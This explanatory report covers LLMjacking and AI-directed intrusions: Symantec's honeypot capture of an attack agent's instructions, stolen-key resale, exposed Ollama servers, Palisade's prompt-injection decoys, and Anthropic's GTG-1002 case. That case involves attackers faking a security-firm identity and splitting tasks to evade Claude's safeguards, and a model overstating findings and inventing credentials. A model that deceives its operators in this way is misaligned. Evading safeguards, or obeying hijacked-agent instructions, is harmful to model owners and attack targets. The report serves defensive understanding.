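# Symantec's October 2026 report on an AI agent built to hijack AI models and run cyberattacks

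## What Symantec reported and the terms needed to follow it

On 21 October 2026, the Threat Hunter Team at the security company Symantec published the instructions of an AI agent built to find other people's unprotected AI models and use them to plan and direct cyberattacks. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions and then carries them out. Symantec had obtained the instructions that summer with a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), drawing on the account by Symantec researchers Priti More and Susmit Yenkar, reported that the operators mistook the decoy for a working model and sent it their full instructions. These told the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that earns cryptocurrency, for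 up to 100,000 steps, without asking a person for approval. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out. Nobody has confirmed a successful attack by this agent on a real target, as *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (Antipov, 2026) noted two days after publication.

The captured agent belonged to the attackers from the start, and its instructions set out what they wanted done. The word "rogue" in some press coverage could be misread to mean that the agent had escaped its makers' control. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also describes the agent as recruiting other agents, but its intended targets were other people's models, which have no plans of their own and only run when they receive a request. "Skynet", the name of the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, was the operators' label for the instruction to keep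 scanning, infecting and mining without asking permission.

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reported a figure of up to 100,000 malicious actions. This is an upper limit in the instructions, and nobody has counted close to that many actions by the agent. Many of the steps under such a limit would be routine, such as looking through the results of an earlier scan.

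Finally, "hijacking" a model means sending it requests without permission and leaving its owner to pay for them. The hijacker doesn't copy, move or change the model, which keeps answering its owner's requests. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, from "large language model", and Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, dates its emergence to May 2024.

### How a program reaches a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text in reply. Larger models need expensive processors, so they usually run on a server. Other programs send text requests to the server over a network, and it returns the model's output. The server's endpoint is the network address where it receives these requests. An exposed endpoint answers requests from anyone on the internet.

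The simplest arrangement is a self-hosted model. A company or hobbyist downloads a publicly released model and runs it on their own hardware, using a server program such as Ollama or vLLM. Many of these servers don't require a password, which does little harm as long as only the owner's machine or office network can reach them. But if the owner opens the server to the internet, perhaps to use it from home, anyone can use the model as freely as the owner can. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites independent researchers who found roughly 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries. That count probably overstates how useful the servers would be to an attacker, since many home machines can run only small models, which would be bad at directing a long series of actions.

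Most of the strongest models run on the computers of companies that sell access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A customer receives an API key, a long secret string that the customer's program sends with each request. API stands for application programming interface, the set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. The company charges the account behind the key for every token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anyone who finds the key in a badly protected file can run up charges on the account until somebody notices and cancels the key.

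An organisation with dozens of programs and several suppliers will often not want to store its keys in every program. It can instead use an AI gateway, a server that receives each program's requests, adds the right key and forwards them to the right supplier. LiteLLM is a common AI gateway. A stranger who finds an open gateway can use the paid models behind it without seeing a key, and an intruder who breaks into the gateway may be able to copy every key it holds. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examined real attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

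The captured agent also looked for MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers a particular tool or data source, such as a customer database, to any model that connects to it, and normally runs no model itself. Someone who finds an exposed server can therefore use the tools or data it offers, but usually can't use it to generate text for free.

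Markovic lists all of these among the things the agent was to look for, along with internal test systems set up in a hurry.

### Why one scanner can find so many products

An attacker can search for most of these products with a single method, even though they come from different makers, because most of them accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models. A request in this format is structured text with named fields. One field holds the name of the model, another holds the conversation so far, and a third can list the actions that the model may request. The reply also has a fixed layout. Other makers adopted the format so that customers could switch suppliers by changing only an address and a key in their software. Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM all support it.

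The format includes a standard query for listing the models a server offers. A scanner, which is a program that tries many network addresses in turn, can send this query to each one. Any compatible server that doesn't require a key returns a list that the scanner can already read, whichever company made the software. Most traffic to exposed model servers seems to consist of requests for this kind of information. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the requests to a set of decoys asked for things like model lists and version numbers, and only about 6% of the addresses that sent requests ever asked a model to generate anything.

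The shared format also helps the attacker after the search. Once an agent can work with one compatible model, its makers need to change little more than the address for it to work with the next one it finds.

Markovic includes MCP servers among the systems that a single scanner can find, but MCP has its own message format. The scanner therefore has to send a second type of query to recognise them, which takes only a small addition to the program. The common format is not a security flaw in itself, because a server that checks for a valid key will reject requests without one, whatever their format.

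### How an agent works

In an AI agent, a program connects the model to the rest of the computer and keeps running until the task is finished, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one.

Suppose a club secretary asks an agent to find the date of the next committee meeting in a folder of minutes and put it in a note. The program sends this goal to the model along with three tool definitions, one each for listing the files in a folder, reading a file and writing a file. A tool definition describes an action the model can request from the program and the details the program will need, such as a file name.

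In the first step, the model outputs a short text request for a list of the files in the folder, and the program sends back their names. In the second, the model requests the most recent minutes, and the program opens that file and returns its contents, which give the date as 14 May. In the third, the model requests a new note containing that date, and the program writes the note and confirms this to the model. The model then outputs an ordinary sentence telling the secretary that the note is ready. Because that sentence contains no request, the program stops.

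The model never touched the folder. It only produced text, and nothing would have happened if the program had ignored that text. An attack works the same way, with a network scanner in place of the file list and a module that tries known weaknesses in place of the file reader. Symantec's researchers, whom Poireault quotes, called the hijacked model "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while the tool's own modules do the scanning, the breaking in and the mining. The captured request contained about 74 tool definitions and a jailbreak, which is a set of instructions written to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse.

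Attackers had sent hostile tool definitions to strangers' models before. Zenity Labs' *bring your own agent hijacking exposed ai backends to power offensive operations* describes a case from 19 March 2026. Someone connected an ordinary desktop program for using language models to an Ollama server and sent it the definitions of 150 tools, for purposes that included attacking networks, websites and cloud systems. In such a case, the program sends descriptions of the tools to the server and keeps the tools themselves.

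Because of this arrangement, each victim sees only part of the attack. The owner of the hijacked model can see text coming in and going out, but the scanning comes from whatever machine runs the attackers' program. The owner of the system under attack sees the scanning but has no direct sign that a language model is choosing the next move, or of whose model it is. An exposed MCP server would be different, because the tool that carries out the action can belong to the victim.

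The model also keeps no memory of its own from one request to the next. In the common format, the program has to resend the goal, the tool definitions and the earlier results, or at least a shortened version of them, at every step. The secretary's agent would send the description of its file reader four times but use it only once. This creates two problems for the operators of an attack agent. Somebody must pay for every request, so a run of many thousands of steps on a commercial model could become very expensive, which gives the operators a good reason to use someone else's account. Every endpoint that receives a request also receives the instructions, so a decoy that ran no tools could still collect the full set.

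### What the honeypot was

A honeypot is a system that researchers make look vulnerable to record what attackers send to it. It has no ordinary users, so almost all of its traffic comes from people scanning the internet, whether criminals or other researchers. A honeypot for AI attacks does not need to contain a model. The ones Lenhard described imitate LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers whose owners seem to have left them open by mistake.

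Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Markovic. Most came from people or programs looking for model endpoints, trying stolen API keys or checking for exposed configuration files. The agent's instructions were a rare find among this routine probing. Because the decoy executed nothing, Symantec could study the instructions without aiding an attack, but it could not watch the agent at work.

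### The operator, the model owner and the target

The captured agent's design involves an attacker and two victims, rather than the single victim of an ordinary break-in. The two victims need not be connected to each other.

The operator is the person or group that runs the attack agent. By sending the agent's requests through a stranger's endpoint or a stolen key, the operator gets the planning done for free. Poireault also reports that the operator stays anonymous and avoids the bans that a model provider would impose for abuse. A provider that notices hostile requests will trace them to the account of the model owner, who is paying for them, so any ban is likely to fall on the owner first. However, the operator risks disclosure, because whoever controls the endpoint can read everything the agent sends there.

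The model owner is the person or organisation whose model or account the operator hijacks. An owner who hosts the model loses processing time and electricity, and the server's intended users may get slower service. If the model is commercial, the owner loses money. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) put victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, and Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, gave figures of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total. These figures are for LLMjacking in general, and no published bill has a known link to the captured agent.

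The target is a separate system that the agent tries to break into with the hijacked model's help. If it succeeds, the target's owner can lose data and passwords. The owner can also lose the use of the machine, because the agent's instructions called for installing a cryptominer, which is software that uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency. Some digital currencies pay new coins to computers that do the long calculations needed to keep the currency's records. Anyone can mine these currencies with their own equipment, but a miner secretly installed by an intruder sends the coins to the intruder, while the machine slows down and its owner pays for the electricity. The day after the agent's instructions arrived, Symantec's decoy received a second request, which contained a hidden script for installing a miner of the currency Monero.

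The same organisation can be both the model owner and the target. For example, an intruder who breaks into a company's AI gateway can copy the keys, spend the company's money on model use and run a cryptominer on the same server.

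## 2024 to early 2026: stolen access to AI models becomes a business

LLMjacking got its name on 6 May 2024, when Alessandro Brucato of Sysdig published *LLMjacking: Stolen Cloud Credentials Used in New AI Attack*. The intruders he described wanted to use expensive models without paying for them. Later, intruders used hijacked models to direct attacks on others.

### From a flawed website to a paid model

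The theft started at a system running an out-of-date version of Laravel, a common toolkit for building web applications. The intruders got in through a security flaw in that version, publicly catalogued since 2021, and copied the cloud credentials they found. A program uses these credentials to identify itself to a company that rents out computing, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). A web application may hold them for a routine purpose, such as storing customers' pictures, but if the account behind them has broad permissions, they can also give access to the language models that the cloud company rents out.

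The intruders wanted access to Claude, an Anthropic model that AWS rents out through a service called Bedrock. To find out what their keys could do, they first ran a script that tested credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Microsoft's Azure, without asking any model for a real answer. On Bedrock, they sent a request with a deliberate mistake. One kind of error message meant that the keys had no access, and another meant that the model was ready to use.

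They also checked whether the account's owner kept copies of prompts and replies. AWS's ordinary activity log records calls to a model but not the prompts or replies themselves. To keep those, the owner has to turn on a separate log.

The intruders apparently shared the access through a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from many users and forwards each one with a key from its store. An AI gateway does much the same for a company, using keys the company pays for. Users of a criminal proxy never see the keys, so they can't copy them, and its operator can replace a cancelled key with another from the store. The checking script referred to a freely available program for this, OAI Reverse Proxy, and some requests during the attack carried that program's identifying label. The program's makers state that it will not use an AWS key whose owner logs prompts.

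Brucato concluded from the proxy that the intruders meant to sell access. The inference was reasonable, but Sysdig had not observed a sale and mentioned extracting training data as another possible motive.

### How Sysdig reached $46,000 a day

The best-known figure from the 2024 report is a cost to the victim of more than $46,000 a day. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, described it as a modelled worst case when looking back on the company's earlier work.

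Claude 2 then cost $0.008 for 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 for 1,000 tokens of output. Brucato took the midpoint, $0.016. AWS let a customer process at most 500,000 tokens a minute, and the calculation assumes that the intruders would reach this limit in four AWS regions (separate groups of data centres) at once:

(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

That is $8 a minute in each region, around the clock, with nobody noticing. The midpoint price also assumes equal amounts of input and output. Chat programs resend the earlier conversation with every new message, so real use usually involves much more input than output, and input is cheaper. If input made up three quarters of the tokens, the same calculation would give $34,560.

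The figure can also be higher, depending on the model. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the worst case at over $100,000 a day for an account with access to Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. If an intruder uses up the whole allowance, AWS will also reject requests from the owner's own programs.

### Who wanted stolen access

By September 2024, Sysdig had logged more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock made with stolen credentials, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July. It also reported that requests rose tenfold in July, but most of that rise came from two bursts, so it is poor evidence of a steady trend.

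About 95% of the prompts were role-play, in which the user talks to the model as if it were a character in a story, and most of this was sexual. The users often connected through SillyTavern, a free program that provides the chat window and the characters but no model, so each user has to supply a key to one. Long conversations with a strong model soon become expensive, and many providers restrict sexual content. As a result, some people who wanted to use models regularly couldn't afford to, and others had lost their accounts.

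Sysdig named three motives for stealing access: free personal use, sale to people whom a model provider had banned, and sale to people in countries under sanctions. Its evidence for the third included a prompt in Russian about a university student's final project, which was a chatbot to give students their timetables and marks. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the student seems to have reached Claude through a bot outside Russia, with stolen AWS credentials.

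These findings overrepresent careless intruders. Sysdig could read prompts only from intruders who hadn't checked whether the account was logging them, and anyone planning a more serious crime would have had more reason to check. Some intruders had become bolder by then, switching on models that the account's owner had never requested and turning off prompt logging where they found it.

One intruder asked a hijacked model to write a script that would keep using hijacked access, save the replies, and try again whenever the model refused. The model was helping to steal more model time, but it had no part in any break-in.

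In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a more organised version of the trade. An amended complaint, described in Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), named four of the people it held responsible, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' publicly exposed credentials, altered the AI services to bypass their safeguards, and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

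Microsoft divided the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, though the court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. The users wanted the model's output itself, much like the role-players on Bedrock.

### What one proxy cost its victims

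In early 2025 Sysdig found a proxy with a public statistics page. The proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in the about four and a half days since its last restart, according to Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025). It held 36 keys for OpenAI, Google, AWS and Azure services, and the seller charged $30 for 30 days of access.

The page listed a cost of $21,868, but it priced every token as input. Sysdig recalculated with the average of the input and output prices and got $49,596. The actual cost was probably between the two. The proxy processed nearly 17,000 tokens per prompt, far more than a typical reply contains, so input must have made up well over half of the tokens.

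Even the higher figure averages about $10,800 a day, less than a quarter of the worst case in the 2024 report, and it was spread unevenly over several accounts. Sysdig attributed almost $39,000 of its total to Claude 3 Opus on AWS, and the page listed only one AWS key. If that key was used for the whole period, its owner faced most of the bill.

At $1 a day per customer, an honest reseller would have needed between 4,800 and 10,800 subscribers to cover these costs. The page showed 18 people using the proxy at that moment. There must have been more subscribers than that, but the price makes sense only for a seller who doesn't pay for the models.

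Other people had specialised in supplying the keys. Sysdig found scripts that sorted stolen credentials by the models they could reach, their spending limits and whether they gave access to billing. It also reported that thieves were testing cloud credentials for model access before selling them. Some keys came from flawed web applications, as in 2024, and others from software packages that developers had published with the keys still inside. One proxy operator added a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek the day after its release in January 2025, and another already held 55 DeepSeek keys.

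Sysdig's report also includes a table of possible losses, which reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month and, for one supplier, nearly $13 million. Sysdig got those estimates by asking ChatGPT, so they deserve much less weight than the proxy's own statistics.

### Counting open Ollama servers

All of these schemes depended on stolen keys, which owners can cancel. As more people began to run models on their own hardware, hijackers could also use open Ollama servers, which required no key. When installed directly on a computer, Ollama accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the network. A common way of installing it inside Docker, a system for packaging software, makes it accept outside connections from the start, unless a firewall blocks them.

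The figure of about 175,000 exposed servers comes from *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet and keeps a searchable index of the systems that respond. Over 293 days, their scans recorded 7.23 million responses from 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

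The total is cumulative, so a server that appeared for one afternoon counts the same as one that ran all year. Of the hosts, 36% appeared exactly once in the scans, while about 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced roughly three quarters of all the replies.

For a second survey, *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from Nankai University in China for a year, to 13 February 2026, missing only three days. They found 152,137 server addresses in total, close to SentinelLABS's number, but only 13,254 answered on an average day and 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses responded on five days or fewer, and about a quarter on only one. About 775 new addresses appeared and 761 dropped out each day, so the daily total stayed fairly steady while the servers behind it changed.

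Neither total counts owners or, strictly, even machines. Xu and colleagues counted internet addresses, so a home computer that gets a new address every week would appear many times over the year, while several servers behind one address could count as one. Their scans also covered only Ollama's usual port (the numbered channel on which a program listens) and only the older, more common type of internet address, so they will have missed some servers. Both surveys may include decoys, since a good decoy answers a scanner just as a real server does. The daily figure of 10,000 to 17,000 is a much better guide than 175,000 to how many open Ollama servers a hijacker could reach at one time.

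The surveys can't show how many of the servers were misused. Xu and colleagues requested only each server's model list and version number, and sent no prompts.

#### What "tool-calling" means in the survey

SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool-calling. This label means only that the server has a model able to ask for actions in the right form. SentinelLABS described it as an ability to run code and reach outside systems, but the tools stay with the program that sends the request, as Ollama's *Tool calling*, a guide for programmers, confirms. The label doesn't show whether the server's owner has connected the model to any files, databases or other tools, though some will have.

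An attack agent brings its own tools, so it would need no more than that from a hijacked model. The 48% is therefore a less alarming sign of danger to the owners' own files than SentinelLABS suggested, but it is still a fair rough measure of how many hosts could serve an agent at all.

The most common size of model, on 26% of SentinelLABS's hosts, was 8 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Models of that size fit on a good home graphics card and are far weaker than those that companies rent out. The single most common model in the Nankai survey was only 271 megabytes and could hardly plan an intrusion. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 endpoints a day. However, many servers hold several models, so one with a small model may also have a better one.

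SentinelLABS estimated that about 5,000 hosts supported tool-calling and were reliably online, with an average uptime of 87%. These hosts are the most useful to a hijacker who wants a model to keep working for hours, and a single one can be enough. In June 2026, Clark reported that a person building an automated attack tool was running it on an open Ollama server.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Also in January 2026, researchers at the company Pillar Security described people who were looking for open servers so they could sell access to them (Cohen and Fogel, 2026, *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*). The researchers had set up decoys that imitated badly configured AI systems, and recorded 35,000 of what they called attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. They used the name Bizarre Bazaar for one of the operations that visited the decoys.

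The figure of 35,000 counts sessions by everyone who attacked the decoys. In a longer version of their report, Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several groups. They give the period as 40 days, although their average of 972 sessions a day fits 36 days better. None of the sessions cost a real model owner anything, because all of them were on decoys.

The operation had three parts, starting with scanning. Automated programs looked for Ollama, vLLM and other servers that accept requests in OpenAI's format. The people behind the operation could also consult Shodan and Censys, public search engines that list devices reachable from the internet. So a server exposed by mistake may be listed there before any criminal has scanned it.

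Validation came next, on average two to eight hours after the scanning. Machines linked to the seller contacted the servers that the scans had found, tried placeholder keys of the kind programmers use in testing, checked which models were available and tested the quality of the replies. A reseller has good reason to do this because many open servers vanish within days or hold only a tiny model.

The third part was a website called "The Unified LLM API Gateway", which sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal, and ran on servers in the Netherlands from a hosting company of the kind that ignores abuse complaints. With so many providers on offer, the site presumably also used stolen keys or open AI gateways, since open Ollama servers can't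 supply OpenAI's or Anthropic's commercial models.

Cohen and Fogel linked the validation to the shop because the two shared network addresses, and linked the shop to a person using the name "Hecker" partly through a greeting on its administration page. This is good evidence that the seller was testing strangers' servers. The link to the scanning is weaker because it rests largely on timing, and the researchers acknowledged that the seller might have just been reading public scan results. In that case, criminals divided the work less than the three-part scheme suggests, and the "scanner" may have been partly a legitimate search engine.

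Pillar presented the operation as the first LLMjacking campaign with both a marketplace and a known operator. Resale itself was older, since Sysdig had found the $30 subscriptions a year earlier and Microsoft had already named people it accused of reselling access. Pillar's case added a seller who looked for unprotected servers as well as stolen keys. Morin concluded that once access is for sale, a buyer needs no technical skill to get it. Buyers might also want more than cheap chat, although neither Sysdig's nor Pillar's account of the market showed customers using it to run intrusions.

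### The separate search for MCP servers

Pillar's decoys also attracted attackers looking for MCP servers, who accounted for 60% of all the attack traffic the decoys received by late January 2026. Cohen and Fogel treated them as a separate group and had found no confirmed connection with Bizarre Bazaar.

An exposed MCP server gives a reseller of model access little to sell, but it may let an intruder reach source code, a company's Slack messages or the controls of its cloud servers. The intruder may also find passwords there for other machines on the same network. Cohen and Fogel thought the group was preparing to spread this way, but they had recorded only its reconnaissance, so its purpose remains their inference.

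## Late 2025 to June 2026: AI models begin to run intrusions

While resellers were building a trade in stolen model access, attacks run by AI agents still looked extremely rare. In 2024, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous uses of AI, set up decoys to detect such attacks. The decoys logged 8,130,731 attempts over about three months. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) classed eight of these, or about one in a million, as possibly made by AI agents.

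### How Palisade told agents from bots

Palisade's decoys imitated poorly protected computers that accept logins over SSH, a standard way to control a remote machine by typing commands. They used ten internet addresses in several countries, and some had domain names that suggested a government defence site. The researchers had the decoys listed in Shodan and Censys to attract more visitors.

For the first test, the researchers hid instructions for a language model in the decoy's login greeting, its replies to common commands and some of its files. One instruction was to enter a made-up command together with the name of the first US president. An ordinary bot runs a fixed list of commands and ignores such text, but an agent's model reads it and may treat it as part of its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If a visitor followed the first instruction, the decoy then displayed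 questions about the visitor's own instructions and goals.

A curious person could also follow the planted text, so the second test measured response times. In Palisade's trials, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast as the agents, so a quick reply was evidence of an AI agent only if the visitor had also followed the planted instructions.

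Reworr and Volkov described two of the eight cases. One visitor passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its instructions. The other followed the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person. The true number may therefore be below eight, but it may also be higher, since an agent that ignored the planted text would have looked like an ordinary bot, and the decoys covered only SSH.

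The count is now mainly of historical interest. Models have improved a great deal since then. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying attack agents, notes that newer agents can recognise and avoid decoys, and cites one design that skips any machine it suspects of being one.

By June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had found Russian state-sponsored attackers using malware that used a language model to generate its commands during the attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) treat that case as a prelude to a much larger operation three months later.

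### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which they called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

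The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of the model. MCP servers connected the model to widely available security tools, including network scanners and password crackers. Many of the jobs looked harmless on their own. The attackers also told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing a client's defences.

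Once it had a target, the model could work for hours with little help. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to the attackers. Anthropic estimated that it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided what data to take and keep. Anthropic's shorter summary estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting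 a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the work.

The review was necessary because the model overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some of its important discoveries were public information. Without the review, an operator could have wasted hours on a break-in that had never happened.

#### How much the 80 to 90% figure means

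Anthropic based the estimate on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. It did not define a unit of work, so the figure is hard to interpret. Counting individual actions would raise the model's share, because the model might make hundreds of small requests between two human decisions. Anthropic described the human share as starting campaigns and approving steps, which apparently leaves out the work of building the framework.

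Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part of the whole system in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". His description is more cautious than Anthropic's published summary, which called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

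Anthropic also corrected the summary a day after publication. It had first put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The corrected text gives thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second, which is still faster than a person can work.

On 17 December 2025, Anthropic's Logan Graham testified under oath to the U.S. House of Representatives that, by a preliminary estimate, the model had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. This figure may be more informative to an attacker than the percentage because it estimates how much labour the framework saved, even though a person still had to check the results.

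### Objections to Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file names, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report therefore gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques were standard and already detectable by existing products. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* noted that Anthropic had not named any of the security tools involved. A researcher known as djnn objected that a threat report should help others recognise a new kind of attack.

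Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham repeated this to Congress and agreed that the campaign had used no fundamentally new techniques. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, since some defenders did receive the indicators, but outsiders still couldn't use them to check Anthropic's account.

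Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had intervened and how reliable the output had been. Anthropic described human intervention only in outline, citing the four to six decisions, and gave no error rates for the output.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The false identity and divided tasks that Anthropic described are a plausible explanation of how the attackers did it. Anthropic still detected the campaign within two weeks of its first confirmed attack, Graham testified.

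Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product when they could build something privately. She suggested they might have wanted people to notice. Graham said the hackers chose an American product because American models were the best available. As evidence that the group was Chinese, he cited the network it used to hide its location, its choice of targets, and activity that matched Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Working hours are easy to fake, so the network evidence matters more, but Anthropic has not published it.

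In Anthropic's June 2026 study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) counted 30 attack techniques in the GTG-1002 campaign, no more than many less dangerous users had tried. They concluded that the group stood out because its framework let the model link the techniques together and carry them out. The study also covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The accounts were selected because they had enough detail to analyse, so the proportions may not hold for all attackers, but they suggest that operations like GTG-1002's were still unusual.

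None of this later material comes from an independent investigation. The objections don't give much reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign, and Klein's account of the human work makes the campaign less surprising. But Anthropic is still the only source for exactly how the work was divided between humans and AI.

### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a real cyberattack carried out by AI from beginning to end. In longer attacks, models ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. In April, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help. The simulated networks were small and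 weakly defended.

A month later, Sysdig recorded what it called its first intrusion driven by an AI agent. Clark (2026) reported in *AI agent at the wheel* that the attacker entered through a copy of marimo, a program for writing and running data analysis in a web browser. The copy was reachable from the internet and had a publicly known flaw that let visitors control the machine. The attacker was searching the machine for passwords and keys within 30 seconds of connecting.

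The search produced two sets of cloud credentials. About an hour later, the attacker used them to open an AWS service that stores secrets, and retrieved a key for logging in to a bastion, a guarded machine through which staff reach an internal network. Over eight short sessions on the bastion, which took 113 seconds in all, the attacker found a database password in a file and copied the contents of an internal database.

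Clark said the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for nearly 69 minutes, from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23. This includes a 48-minute pause between the end of the marimo session and the first use of the cloud credentials. Without the pause, the attack took about 21 minutes. Elsewhere, Clark describes the pause as only four minutes long, but that figure matches the time between the first use of the credentials and the first login to the bastion.

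Nobody outside the operation knows what happened during the pause, and a person could have looked through the stolen credentials then and decided what to do next. Clark's evidence for an agent comes mainly from the 113 seconds on the bastion.

Clark did not name a victim or say whether the systems were decoys. The detailed record of commands could have come from either a closely monitored company network or decoys, so the case is better evidence of how the attacker worked than of damage to a real organisation.

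### Could a person with a script have done it?

Sysdig saw no messages between the attacker's program and a model. Clark inferred from four signs in the commands that a model was in control. The main alternative explanations are a prewritten script and a person pasting in prepared commands, perhaps written by a chatbot.

#### Guesses about an unfamiliar database

Nothing on the bastion identified the application that used the database, but the attacker asked for six tables by name. The names resembled those in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. One of the six tables, a table of credentials, does not exist in any released version of Langflow. Clark concluded that an agent had guessed the names from its general knowledge.

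The order of events weakens this argument. The attacker requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before opening the credentials table and 30 seconds before requesting all six, so the names could have come from that list. A person could have read them there, or a script could have picked out any table whose name suggested passwords or keys. A model could have done the same, but the choice of tables is poor evidence that one did.

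#### A comment in Chinese

One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". Comments don't affect what the commands do, and one about what to try next serves little purpose in a finished script. Language models often write such comments when they plan a step, but people also leave notes for themselves, and a script copied from a chatbot can contain comments its user never removed.

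Clark argued that a person could not have kept up the pace of the commands, which arrived from six network addresses. The addresses are weak evidence, because the attacker was using a Cloudflare service that automatically sends requests through different locations. The pace was also slower than Clark's phrase "sub-second" suggests. Elsewhere he gives one block of commands every ten seconds, and the blocks he printed times for are 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person could paste prepared commands at that speed. Palisade had treated delays of more than ten seconds as a sign of a human, although a model writing a long block of commands also takes longer than Palisade's test agents did.

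#### Commands that suit a program reading the results

The commands put dividing lines between results, shortened some of the output, discarded error messages and combined several database queries into one. These features make sense for an agent, which has to send the results to a model that can read only a limited amount of text. They would be less useful to a person reading the results on a screen while working.

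These habits are also common in good scripts, as Clark acknowledged of each one individually. Someone who saves the results of many commands in one file has the same reasons to separate the results and keep them short. The habits suggest the attacker had automated the work, but they can't show whether a model chose the commands.

#### Results carried from one step to the next

The attacker used the password from the file to open the database. Earlier, it had asked AWS for a list of stored secrets and requested one of them 20 seconds later. A script that only repeats a fixed list of commands could not have done this. Clark accepted that a more elaborate script could extract such values and that a person could copy them by hand.

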